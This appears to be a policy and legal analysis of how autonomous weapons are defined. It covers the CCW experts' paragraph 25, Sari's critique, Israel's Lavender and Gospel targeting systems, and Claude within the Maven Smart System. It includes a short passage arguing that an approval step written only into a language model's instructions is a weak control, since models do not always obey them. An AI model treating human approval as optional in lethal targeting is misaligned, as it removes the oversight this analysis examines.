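Sari objects to the list of verbs itself. Since people and machines share the selecting, a definition that hands "identify" or "select" wholly to one side misdescribes the work. He finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the Group's debates:

- detecting that something is there;
- confirming that it is the target somebody already chose;
- matching it to a stored profile;
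- building that profile in advance;
- classifying the thing in law as a military objective.

A munition that hunts lorries detects targets and matches them to a profile that people built. Other work, such as an analyst's check on whether an informant is reliable, neither identifies nor chooses a target. Sari would therefore return to "select and engage", use "select" for the whole process, and ask which parts people perform before they activate the weapon and which parts they delegate.

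He reaches the same conclusion from the law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, characterize the target in law, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one characterized. He calls this last step individuation. In the Lieber Institute version of his argument, he points out that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

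In the depot strike, people can complete all four parts before the aircraft takes off, but in the attack on the lorries they cannot. They can decide in advance that ammunition lorries are lawful targets and set how close a match must be, but nobody can confirm that a particular vehicle is one of those lorries until the munition has found it. The munition then confirms this indirectly. Sari's example is Israel's SPICE-250, a guided weapon that learns the visual features of a type of target before the strike and compares them with what its seeker detects. Visible features such as a lorry's shape stand in for legally relevant facts such as its cargo, which usually cannot be seen from the air.

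The ICRC takes a different view of which judgements people must make themselves. According to the Lieber Institute article, it holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that to a machine process. Because nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on the types of target, the area and the duration.

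Sari has three replies. First, gathering data and judging a match are part of verification, so the distinction between technical work and legal judgement fails. Second, there is no particular object to classify at activation. Third, the ICRC insists that attackers keep checking their information during an attack, which only the machine can do in an autonomous attack. He argues that if people had to make every legal determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not claim that; it wants to ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

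The ICRC has a better answer than this suggests. A commander who knows that the road is closed to civilians tonight has already judged something about every vehicle that could be on it. The munition's match then adds little, and the legal judgement is still the commander's. On an open road, the same commander would be relying on the munition to distinguish an ammunition lorry from a removal van. The argument works best for weapons used within the kind of limits the ICRC proposes, and the two positions differ less in practice than in theory. Sari too would let a weapon take over a verification task only where the operator can anticipate how it will perform and can account for its performance afterwards.

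When headquarters software is used, the duty to verify, unlike paragraph 25, applies to the people who plan the depot strike, whatever tools they use and whatever those tools are called. Even if a language model has gathered the information and assessed the sources, the planners must still do everything feasible to verify the target. France's delegate said on 31 August that a system outside the characterization is still subject to the law of war, so leaving it out creates no legal void. This is a serious defence of a narrow definition, but the duty does not specify how a planner should check a model's summary of forty reports, or how much checking is feasible with an hour left.

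The ICRC supported the paragraph. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The ICRC was writing before the last week's changes, when the draft still had the words "functionally integrated". It objected to what the rest of the text permitted. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule confining the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its example of the danger is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its ordinary route. The ammunition lorries might pose the same problem. If the enemy had hired them from a haulage firm, they would be lawful targets only while they served the army, but a profile based on their shape would still match them afterwards.

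### Where the weapon system ends

Lawyers generally take a weapon system to mean a weapon plus the equipment it needs to work. Sari thinks "functionally integrated" preserved this limit and "operating together" may have lost it. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, yet the two plainly operate together.

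Modern forces link many sensors, computers and weapons in networks. One drone may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The combination that carries out an attack can change from hour to hour. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that, under the new wording, it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon system, and that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might count as part of one because it *may* feed into such an attack. That equipment might then need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. He doubts that the drafters intended this.

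Delegates disagreed about what the change did. The United Arab Emirates' representative found the old phrase more precise and thought the new one might be broader. Pakistan's representative accepted the new phrase on the understanding that it covers components spread across separate units, while Bangladesh's feared that it would create uncertainty about such networks. Earlier that afternoon, Australia's delegate had said, when discussing "functionally integrated", that the text did not aim to capture decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. The Chair replaced that phrase shortly afterwards.

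Paragraph 25 describes combinations, so a sensor or a language model could be part of an autonomous weapon system without being one. Sari's worry needs qualifying, though, because the combination as a whole must be able to attack without human intervention. The paragraph does not cover a model that proposes the depot to a board, which sends a crewed aircraft, however loosely one reads "together".

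The result is different for the attack on the lorries. Suppose an agent at headquarters reads the night's reports, chooses the stretch of road and the hour, and sends both to the circling munition. An officer approves the stretch of road. She has determined an area and a class of vehicle, which sub-paragraph (a) treats as compatible with autonomy. The munition is autonomous under either wording. The agent is arguably part of the system under "operating together", but probably not under "functionally integrated", because the munition could fly without it, as the battery could fire without the weather station.

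The new wording may therefore cover some planning software that the Pentagon's directive does not, which is an advantage if one thinks such software needs review. But that coverage depends on the weapon used at the end of the process. The same agent might do far more to determine the attack on the depot, by finding the sheds and writing the case for striking them, and still not be covered because a board and an aircrew come after it.

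### A language model that assigns interceptors

Air-defence crews must decide which interceptor to fire at which incoming missile, a task known as weapon-target assignment. In the standard version, each threat has a value *V* for the damage it would do, and each interceptor has a probability *p* of stopping the threat it is fired at. If *n* interceptors are fired at a threat, and they hit or miss independently, the expected damage from that threat is *V*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The best assignment minimises the total expected damage across all threats.

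A battery might have three interceptors left, each with a 70 per cent chance of a hit, when one missile is heading for a hospital, valued at 10, and another for a warehouse, valued at 4. Using two interceptors to protect the hospital and one for the warehouse leaves expected damage of 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. Reversing the split leaves 3 + 0.36 = 3.36, and using all three for the hospital leaves 0.27 + 4 = 4.27.

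Ordinary optimisation software can solve this from numbers that people enter. A language model could do more of the work, because it can read reports and instructions and supply the numbers itself. If it read a report that the patients had left the hospital this morning, it might cut the hospital's value to 2. The better split would then be one interceptor for the hospital and two for the warehouse. If the report was wrong, the patients would have less protection even though the arithmetic was correct.

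It is not obvious that such a model selects targets. With three interceptors and two missiles, it assigns at least one interceptor to each missile, so it only distributes the weapons. Sari treats matching weapons to targets as a choice of means. But with one interceptor left, the model must choose which missile to engage and which to let through. The same model with the same prompt starts selecting targets when ammunition runs low. A task-based definition can account for this, because the system is capable of selecting targets from the start, but someone who tested it only with enough interceptors for every missile might describe its task differently.

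Now suppose that the battery has no human in the sequence. A radar detects the missiles and matches them to stored profiles, the model assigns the interceptors, and the launchers fire. The crew has only specified which kinds of object to treat as hostile. Paragraph 25 covers this system because its weapons and components together identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Choosing a set of potential targets in advance does not exclude it, and neither does using a language model as one component. The label also fits, since no person chose which missile to engage. The only possible ground for excluding the battery is the phrase about loss of life, because shooting down an unmanned missile need not kill anybody. But if the same interceptors can bring down a crewed aircraft, the battery has the required capability. If it fired anti-vehicle munitions instead of interceptors,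 the question of loss of life would hardly arise.

In a second version, the model's assignments appear on a screen and nothing launches until an officer approves each one. A menu setting, meant for when too many missiles arrive at once, turns this step off. Whether the characterization covers the battery depends on what "capable" means. If it refers to the system as the crew has set it up, the battery is covered only when the approval step is off. If it refers to the system as built, the battery is always covered, because it can do everything without the officer.

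The Chair's statement supports the broader reading, since he said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". Sub-paragraph (a) supports the narrower one, because it excludes a system when the people carrying out "the attack" determine the target, which seems to require judging each attack separately. The two are reasonably consistent if they apply at different times. When engineers test the battery and lawyers review it, no attack is in progress, so they can assess only its capability, which includes the menu setting. In a particular attack, that use falls outside the characterization if an officer really picks the target. The July draft required realistic testing and predictable identification, selection and engagement. On this reading, rules of that kind would apply to the battery before it entered service, even if its owners promised to leave the approval step on. Paragraph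 25 does not say this explicitly, and a state that wanted to avoid the label could defend the narrower reading.

The paragraph also does not specify how easy the switch has to be, though the threshold must lie somewhere between changing a menu setting and rewriting software. If the approval step is only a line in the model's instructions telling it to wait for the officer, the battery is capable of firing without her on any sensible reading, because language models do not always follow instructions. A separate program that blocks the launch command until she enters a code is a stronger barrier. Engineers could rewrite that program too, but they could also rewrite the software of many remotely controlled weapons, so a test that counted every possible rewrite would cover far more than the Group had in mind.

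The approval step can also stay on but involve little human judgment. If missiles are seconds away and the officer accepts every assignment, she may be rubber-stamping. Sari records that some delegations objected to requiring all three tasks because a person's nominal approval of machine-proposed targets could take the whole system out of the characterization. He accepts the concern and thinks a broad meaning of "select" answers it, since a final click is only a small part of selecting. But he also wants to keep the exclusion for cases in which personnel determine the specific target, so the question becomes what counts as "determining" a target. The Chair spoke of targets that people "have themselves determined" and gave the example of a formation they had identified, which suggests that determining a target takes more than agreeing to a list. However, he was distinguishing a group from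 a class, not addressing rubber-stamping. Bangladesh's delegate had asked for the exclusion to require "meaningful human determination", but the understanding the Chair recorded contains no such standard.

The officer might also approve twenty targets at noon and leave the model to decide when to strike each one. Ireland's delegate argued that a person's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates. On 31 August the Chair therefore proposed that personnel should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". Pakistan's delegate called this the most important improvement in the text. The delegates of Singapore and India objected that nobody knows exactly when even an ordinary missile will hit. Türkiye's delegate feared that weapons which choose their own firing moment would count as autonomous even when a person had designated the target. The British and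 American delegates suggested "circumstances" and "timing of the attack" instead. The dispute shows that delegates thought an approval could become outdated. They were concerned with weapons that lie in wait, but an approved target list in a headquarters becomes outdated in the same way.

Supporters of the paragraph can argue that most of these gaps could be closed with a sentence each. One could state that capability includes any mode a user can switch on, and another that determining a target requires information beyond the machine's recommendation. Ireland's delegate thought it futile to look for a watertight text before negotiations had begun, and a working characterization is meant to be provisional. These additions would probably be enough for the battery. They would not cover the model that proposes the depot, because people receive its output and then choose whether to send a crewed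 aircraft.

### The Review Conference

The September report asked the Convention's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the agreed elements and decide how the Group's work should continue, the Group's Chair explained at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. Human Rights Watch described the report as "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), but counted a record number of states in favour of binding rules. In October the Peruvian ambassador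 Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The conference met in November and did not agree to open treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the experts will continue drafting rules until 2028, and that the conference left them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Their work still concerns weapons, while separate UN talks cover military AI more broadly. Sub-paragraph (c) allows the experts to reopen the wording, so they could use the two years to say when a system counts as "capable"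 and what it means to "determine" a target.

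## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

By November 2024, when the experts in Geneva dropped the clause about systems that "support" identifying and selecting targets, the Israeli military had been using such software through a year of war in Gaza. Two programs, neither of which can fire a weapon, have drawn most of the attention. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender deals with people, and the military and some of its own intelligence officers disagree about what it does.

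Most of the public detail comes from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, which interviewed intelligence personnel on condition of anonymity. The Israeli military disputes much of what the personnel said.

### From surveillance data to a list

According to Israel's military (IDF, 2024), the Gospel combines data from separate intelligence collections and suggests structures that are more likely than others to be linked to an armed group, and an analyst then investigates each suggestion. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reported, based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, that the recommendations included the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. One former officer said that the person reviewing each target did not need to spend long on it.

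The main change was speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine" produced 100 in a day. He had just described a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers that relies on AI, so he may have been counting finished targets rather than the software's raw suggestions. Intelligence sources said that in the wars of 2014 and 2021, the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of valuable ones within a few weeks. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, and after two months it had not run out. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said AI was helping it select many of its targets and was reducing civilian casualties.

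According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Lavender's developers gave the system data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they shared. It then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, lists features that such a program might use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. A separate program called Where's Daddy? tracked potential targets and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home.

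Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method that a Unit 8200 officer described in a 2023 lecture. The training data contain people whom the army already suspects and a much larger group whom nobody has classified, but no confirmed civilians. The program can therefore learn how known members differ from everyone else, but the result is reliable only if the unknown members resemble the known ones. They may not have, since a senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and these were the people it now wanted to find. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. Training the program on those workers' data would make it more likely to flag other civilians who use their phones in similar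 ways.

### What six intelligence officers said

The witnesses for the Lavender investigation were six intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets for assassination. They knew what their superiors told them to check and how long the checks took, but were less likely to know what lawyers and commanders did with a target afterwards or whether other units worked the same way.

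In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after an officer had cross-checked the evidence about each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. The list grew from dozens of people to tens of thousands. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged, and found that it had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

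Four of the six officers said that Lavender had flagged about 37,000 people. B. described this as the peak and said that the number depended on the threshold. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets.

For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was an officer confirming that the target was a man. The armed groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, often just long enough to hear whether a voice was male, and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike also depended on a separate estimate of how many civilians it would kill. But two of the officers said that for much of the early war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, without weighing each case.

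Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, though others agreed that checks were minimal. The officers' accounts also conflict about timing. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. If the army approved the unchecked use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, the approval had very little time to affect that bombing. Another source said that a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades were already inside Gaza, the list of people to track expanded to everyone Lavender had flagged. The testimony is therefore good evidence that some officers approved targets with minimal checks, but much weaker evidence of how many strikes followed.

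### What the military says analysts must do

The military calls these claims false. Its fullest account, last updated on 19 October 2026, describes three human decisions. An analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion from the Gospel and decide whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike and decides whether to carry it out. The IDF also says its procedures forbid analysts to identify a target solely on the basis of either program.

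The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives. Such a database is unrelated to general-purpose AI models. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. The speaker, a colonel who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a program that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said officers then set a threshold. He also said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Human Rights Watch believes the program was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The military could have stopped using it, or could be using "identifies" in a narrow sense, but neither of its statements explains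 the discrepancy.

The colonel's lecture does support the military on another point, because he stressed that people make the final decision. The written procedure could also be real even if the officers' testimony is true, because a commander under pressure for targets can tell staff to skip an independent examination that the procedure requires. The military's account describes the rules but doesn't give figures for how long analysts spend on a suggestion or how many they reject. Those figures would be a better response to B. than the rules are.

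Outside experts have had to judge between the two accounts without access to the software. RUSI, a British defence think tank, first published a sceptical commentary on the Gospel, arguing that people probably still created the targets while the machine looked for patterns in the data. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from mid-2024, conceded that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. It judged that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but said nobody could fully assess the claims unless the military opened its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

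Later reporting has added more about the data than about the approvals. Reporting from 2025, excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a cloud archive in which Unit 8200 has stored millions of Palestinian phone calls a day since 2022. Three sources from the unit said that the archive had helped prepare deadly strikes. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, netzpolitik.org's September 2026 interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. That argument relies more on interpretation than on new witnesses to the 20-second check, and it appeared in the magazine that published the original testimony.

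### What a check of 20 seconds can catch

Suppose that Lavender recommends 1,000 people and that 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, as in the army's sample. Suppose also, for illustration, that 20 of the 100 people wrongly flagged are women, that officers always notice when a recommended person is a woman, and that they never reject a correct recommendation. For comparison, assume that an analyst who spent an hour reading the underlying intelligence would catch 90 of the 100 mistakes.

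| Check on each person | Total time | Mistakes caught | Mistakes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Man or woman, 20 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes | 20 | 80 |
| Reading the intelligence, 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 90 | 10 |

The 20-second check would approve 980 people, 80 of them by mistake, so the error rate would fall only from 10 per cent to about 8. A longer version of the same check would do no better. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and listening to that man's voice for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would not show that he is the wrong target.

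One officer defended the practice by saying that a war leaves no time to examine the evidence against every junior militant. The figures only partly support this. If "dozens" means 60, B.'s checks took him 20 minutes a day. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 300 analysts about 15 working days, and Kochavi's targeting unit had hundreds of staff. They had other work, and the longer checks would have delayed strikes. But a man's membership in Hamas rarely changes from one night to the next, so analysts could have checked it before anyone began tracking him to his home. The army seems to have decided that checking a junior militant did not justify an hour of an analyst's time.

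The assumed error rate of 10 per cent may also be too low. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or between 66 and 134 mistakes in 1,000. The staff who checked the sample were reportedly testing for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs a civil government, so they may have counted as correct some people who were not lawful targets.

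Lowering the threshold would raise the error rate, because it adds people whom the program rates as less likely to be militants. The earlier +972 investigation reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If Lavender was right about 90 per cent of 37,000 people, it had found 33,300 militants, more than that estimate. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, or the estimate could have been too low. But Lavender would still have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza, which a classifier working from phone records is unlikely to do. It is more plausible that the error rate at the peak was well above the rate in the sample.

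These figures exclude the civilians whom strikes on correctly identified militants would kill. If the army permitted 15 civilian deaths for each junior target, the people wrongly flagged could be a small share of the civilians killed.

### Rubber-stamping without a general-purpose model

If the officers' testimony is accurate, people can lose nearly all influence over who becomes a target even when the targeting system is not a general-purpose model. Lavender had one fixed task, scoring people for their resemblance to known militants, so a reviewer could in principle have tested it before the war began.

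Lavender complicates the argument that general-purpose AI is why task-based definitions fail. Defenders of those definitions can argue that the list of tasks just needs to include nominating people for attack. The Pentagon's drafters could write that rule in a sentence, and it would easily cover Lavender.

The repair would be worth making because it would bring the program under review, but it would not show whether a person was deciding anything. Under the military's account, Lavender organises information and an analyst investigates, while under B.'s account, it produces a name and an officer listens to a voice. Even if both sides agreed that the program nominates people, the same software could support either practice. The practices differ in what the officer knows and is allowed to do, which a list of the machine's tasks leaves out.

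The fixed task helped to weaken the check. Because the program did only one thing, the army could measure its error rate, and the officers said the army then used the result as a reason to stop looking at individual cases. B. said of the system, "It has proven itself." From an error rate of 10 per cent, a commander can expect about 100 mistakes among 1,000 people, but an officer cannot work out whether the man on her screen is one of them, and the duty to verify applies to each target.

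B. also defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, and a careful comparison might show that Lavender made fewer mistakes than grieving officers would have. But this defence supports letting the machine choose, and doesn't support the claim that a person chose.

B. was following instructions, so his behaviour was not automation bias. He knew that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, and he did not overlook contrary evidence, because he was not required to look for any. Experiments on deference to machines usually test whether people overrule a recommendation when they are free to, but these officers were rubber-stamping under orders. Better training or a clearer display would not have changed that.

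People still chose to attack junior militants at home, set the score at which a person became a target, accepted the error rate and fixed the permitted number of civilian deaths. These were important decisions, but they were about a class of people. On B.'s account, Lavender then picked the individual, in much the same sense as the circling munition picked an ammunition lorry. Only the lorry strike counts as autonomous, because an officer spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, though without reviewing the choice.

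### A language model trained on intercepted Arabic

In March 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian communications. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* cites three security sources who confirmed the model's existence. One source said the training material included 100 billion words of Arabic. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described the project in a little-noticed public lecture in 2024. He explained that existing models handled formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects the unit intercepts. According to the Jerusalem Post, the model was also meant to understand Lebanese dialects.

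The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. They had no evidence that anyone had used it to choose a target for an air strike. The sources spoke mostly about arrests in the West Bank. Smaller language models already transcribe and translate calls there, and pick out people who use words that suggest "troublemaking". The military declined to answer specific questions, but said professionals rigorously oversee its use of such tools.

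The larger model was meant to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said that an officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met. Lavender has one built-in question, and its output is always a number. With a language model, an officer could ask whether a man had met a known commander since June, then which of his neighbours had talked about weapons, and then ask for a summary of the case against him.

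Each of these is a different task with its own error rate. The army could check several hundred of Lavender's scores and learn something about the rest, but it would learn little from checking answers about meetings about how well the model interprets sarcasm in a conversation about weapons. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. An officer who asks what connects a man to Hamas will tend to get a list of connections, and may never learn that the man drives an ambulance and telephones everyone on the street.

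A language model can also invent facts, such as a meeting that never took place. Lavender could give a harmless man a score of 90, but it could not make that kind of error. Goshen acknowledged that language models often produce answers that make no sense.

A bigger change is that a language model can support its recommendation with a paragraph that cites calls, names associates and explains why they matter. An officer who sees only a score of 90 knows that it comes without an explanation. If she approves the target without opening the file, she has good reason to suspect, as B. did, that she is adding nothing. Reading a model's explanation takes longer than 20 seconds and resembles an examination of the evidence. The military's rules require the analyst to examine a suggestion independently, but the same model could have produced both the suggestion and the material for examining it, so even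 a ten-minute review might not provide an independent check.

The same ability could make the human check much better by giving the officer information that Lavender's score does not. She could ask whether someone else had been using the phone in October, a question that would expose the most common mistake B. described. She could also ask for the strongest evidence that the man is a civilian, and listen to any calls the model cited.

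Whether a user benefits from the model's answer depends on her being able to check it against something other than the model. Sources told the reporters that commanders in the West Bank who don't know Arabic already read intercepted material in Hebrew translation, without going through the unit's language centres. If one of these commanders asked for the original call, he would have to rely on a second model's translation to understand it.

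### How the definitions classify each system

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor paragraph 25 binds Israel's use of these programs, but under their wording the Gospel is clearly not an autonomous weapon. It contains no weapon, and it recommends a building to people who then decide whether to bomb it. Even if a lawyer treated the Gospel, the aircraft and the bomb as one system, that system would be semi-autonomous under the directive, as with the planning model in the depot strike. That label fits the Israeli military's account of the Gospel well, since an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each make a separate judgement.

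Lavender does not count as an autonomous weapon on either account of how the army used it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons and so had some incentive to classify Lavender as one, says that none of the Israeli tools qualifies, because a person separately decides on and carries out each attack, but that they present similar problems. On B.'s account, the classification is correct about the weapon but misleading about the choice of target. The directive defines selection as "identification", which describes what Lavender did better than what B. did.

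A stricter reading of "determine" in paragraph 25 would not change the result. If the word required information beyond the machine's recommendation, B. would have determined nothing, but an aircrew would still have to release the bomb. The definition counts the crew's intervention even though they can confirm only that they have the right house and cannot tell from the air whether the man inside is a militant.

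Where's Daddy? also falls outside both definitions, because it only sends an alert and an officer then marks the house. It finds the moment for the strike, a task the experts in Geneva discussed only for weapons that choose when to fire.

The language model is the furthest from meeting either definition. It isn't connected to a weapon, and no one has shown that it has nominated a target. If an officer used it to write the case for bombing a house, its classification would be the same as when it translated a call about a lift home from school.

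## The Maven Smart System and Claude in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven is the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, and during the war it included Claude, a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude was part of the software that US staff used to prepare strikes, whereas Israel's language model may never have helped anyone choose a target. This war is therefore a better test of how a general-purpose model fits the existing definitions.

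On the first morning, a missile also destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics blamed AI within days. The evidence now points mainly to an outdated database entry, although AI may have helped turn that error into a strike.

### From sensor to strike order

Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and does much more. The data company Palantir builds it, and more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It has five main parts.

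Maven first gathers data, which can include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Before Maven, much of this data arrived on separate terminals in formats that didn't match, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

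Recognition models, which are narrow programs like the vehicle classifier described earlier, then search the images. When one finds something that looks like a target, it puts a yellow box around the object on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label.

The detections appear on a shared live map, which also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Workflow tools let users order strikes from the map. When a user clicks on a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking into account time, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that this had once taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. By September, Maven had replaced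 "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The language model is the newest part of Maven. Palantir connects it to the rest of the system through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS saw unpublished Palantir documents that describe three tools built on this platform. The first lets users analyse documents they upload, the second provides assistants connected to an organisation's own information and tools, and the third lets staff build new functions without writing code.

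A reviewer could write down what each of the first four parts does and test it. For example, the recognition models label objects, and the ranking algorithm compares weapons. The tools built on the language model have no fixed list of tasks. The third tool is meant to let users invent tasks that neither Palantir nor the Pentagon had thought of.

### What Claude did in the war

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS says that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language functions since then, and several news organisations have reported that the US military used Claude through Maven in Iran. Little else is publicly known.

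The New York Times gives the most specific account, in an article that the Oman Observer republished as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). According to the article, Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a model that quickly scans and summarises relevant documents and feeds the results into Maven.

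Military leaders have given less detail. In a video statement on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans make the final decisions. He also said that AI tools can turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He did not say which tools did which work, or how long a person takes to make a final decision.

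Anything more about what officers asked Claude to do in the Iran war is inference from what the software can do. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency, which produces the image-recognition models, credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. In 2023, Palantir published a demonstration in which an analyst asks an assistant for courses of action and then carries out parts of the plan, but the company was still planning the features it showed.

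There are two readings of these facts. The first is that Maven with Claude chose and ranked targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Klare does not say which component does the ranking, so his account is stronger evidence about Maven as a whole than about Claude.

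On the second reading, commentators have paid far too much attention to Claude. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* argues that Maven matters more than the language model inside it, and that the organisation around Maven matters at least as much. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff break that plan into daily orders. Maven compresses some of these steps. The article, drawing on the Economist's Shashank Joshi, describes Claude as something like a sophisticated interface that coordinates the other parts. Maven could presumably run without Claude, but operators would do more by hand. Much of the underlying software is older than any large language model.

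Forecast International acknowledges that its account of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative, but it fits the detailed reporting better than the claim that Claude picked the targets. Later events also partly support it. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon was ready by September to move its classified AI work to other models within weeks, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. If Maven works about as well with a different model, Claude in particular was not essential.

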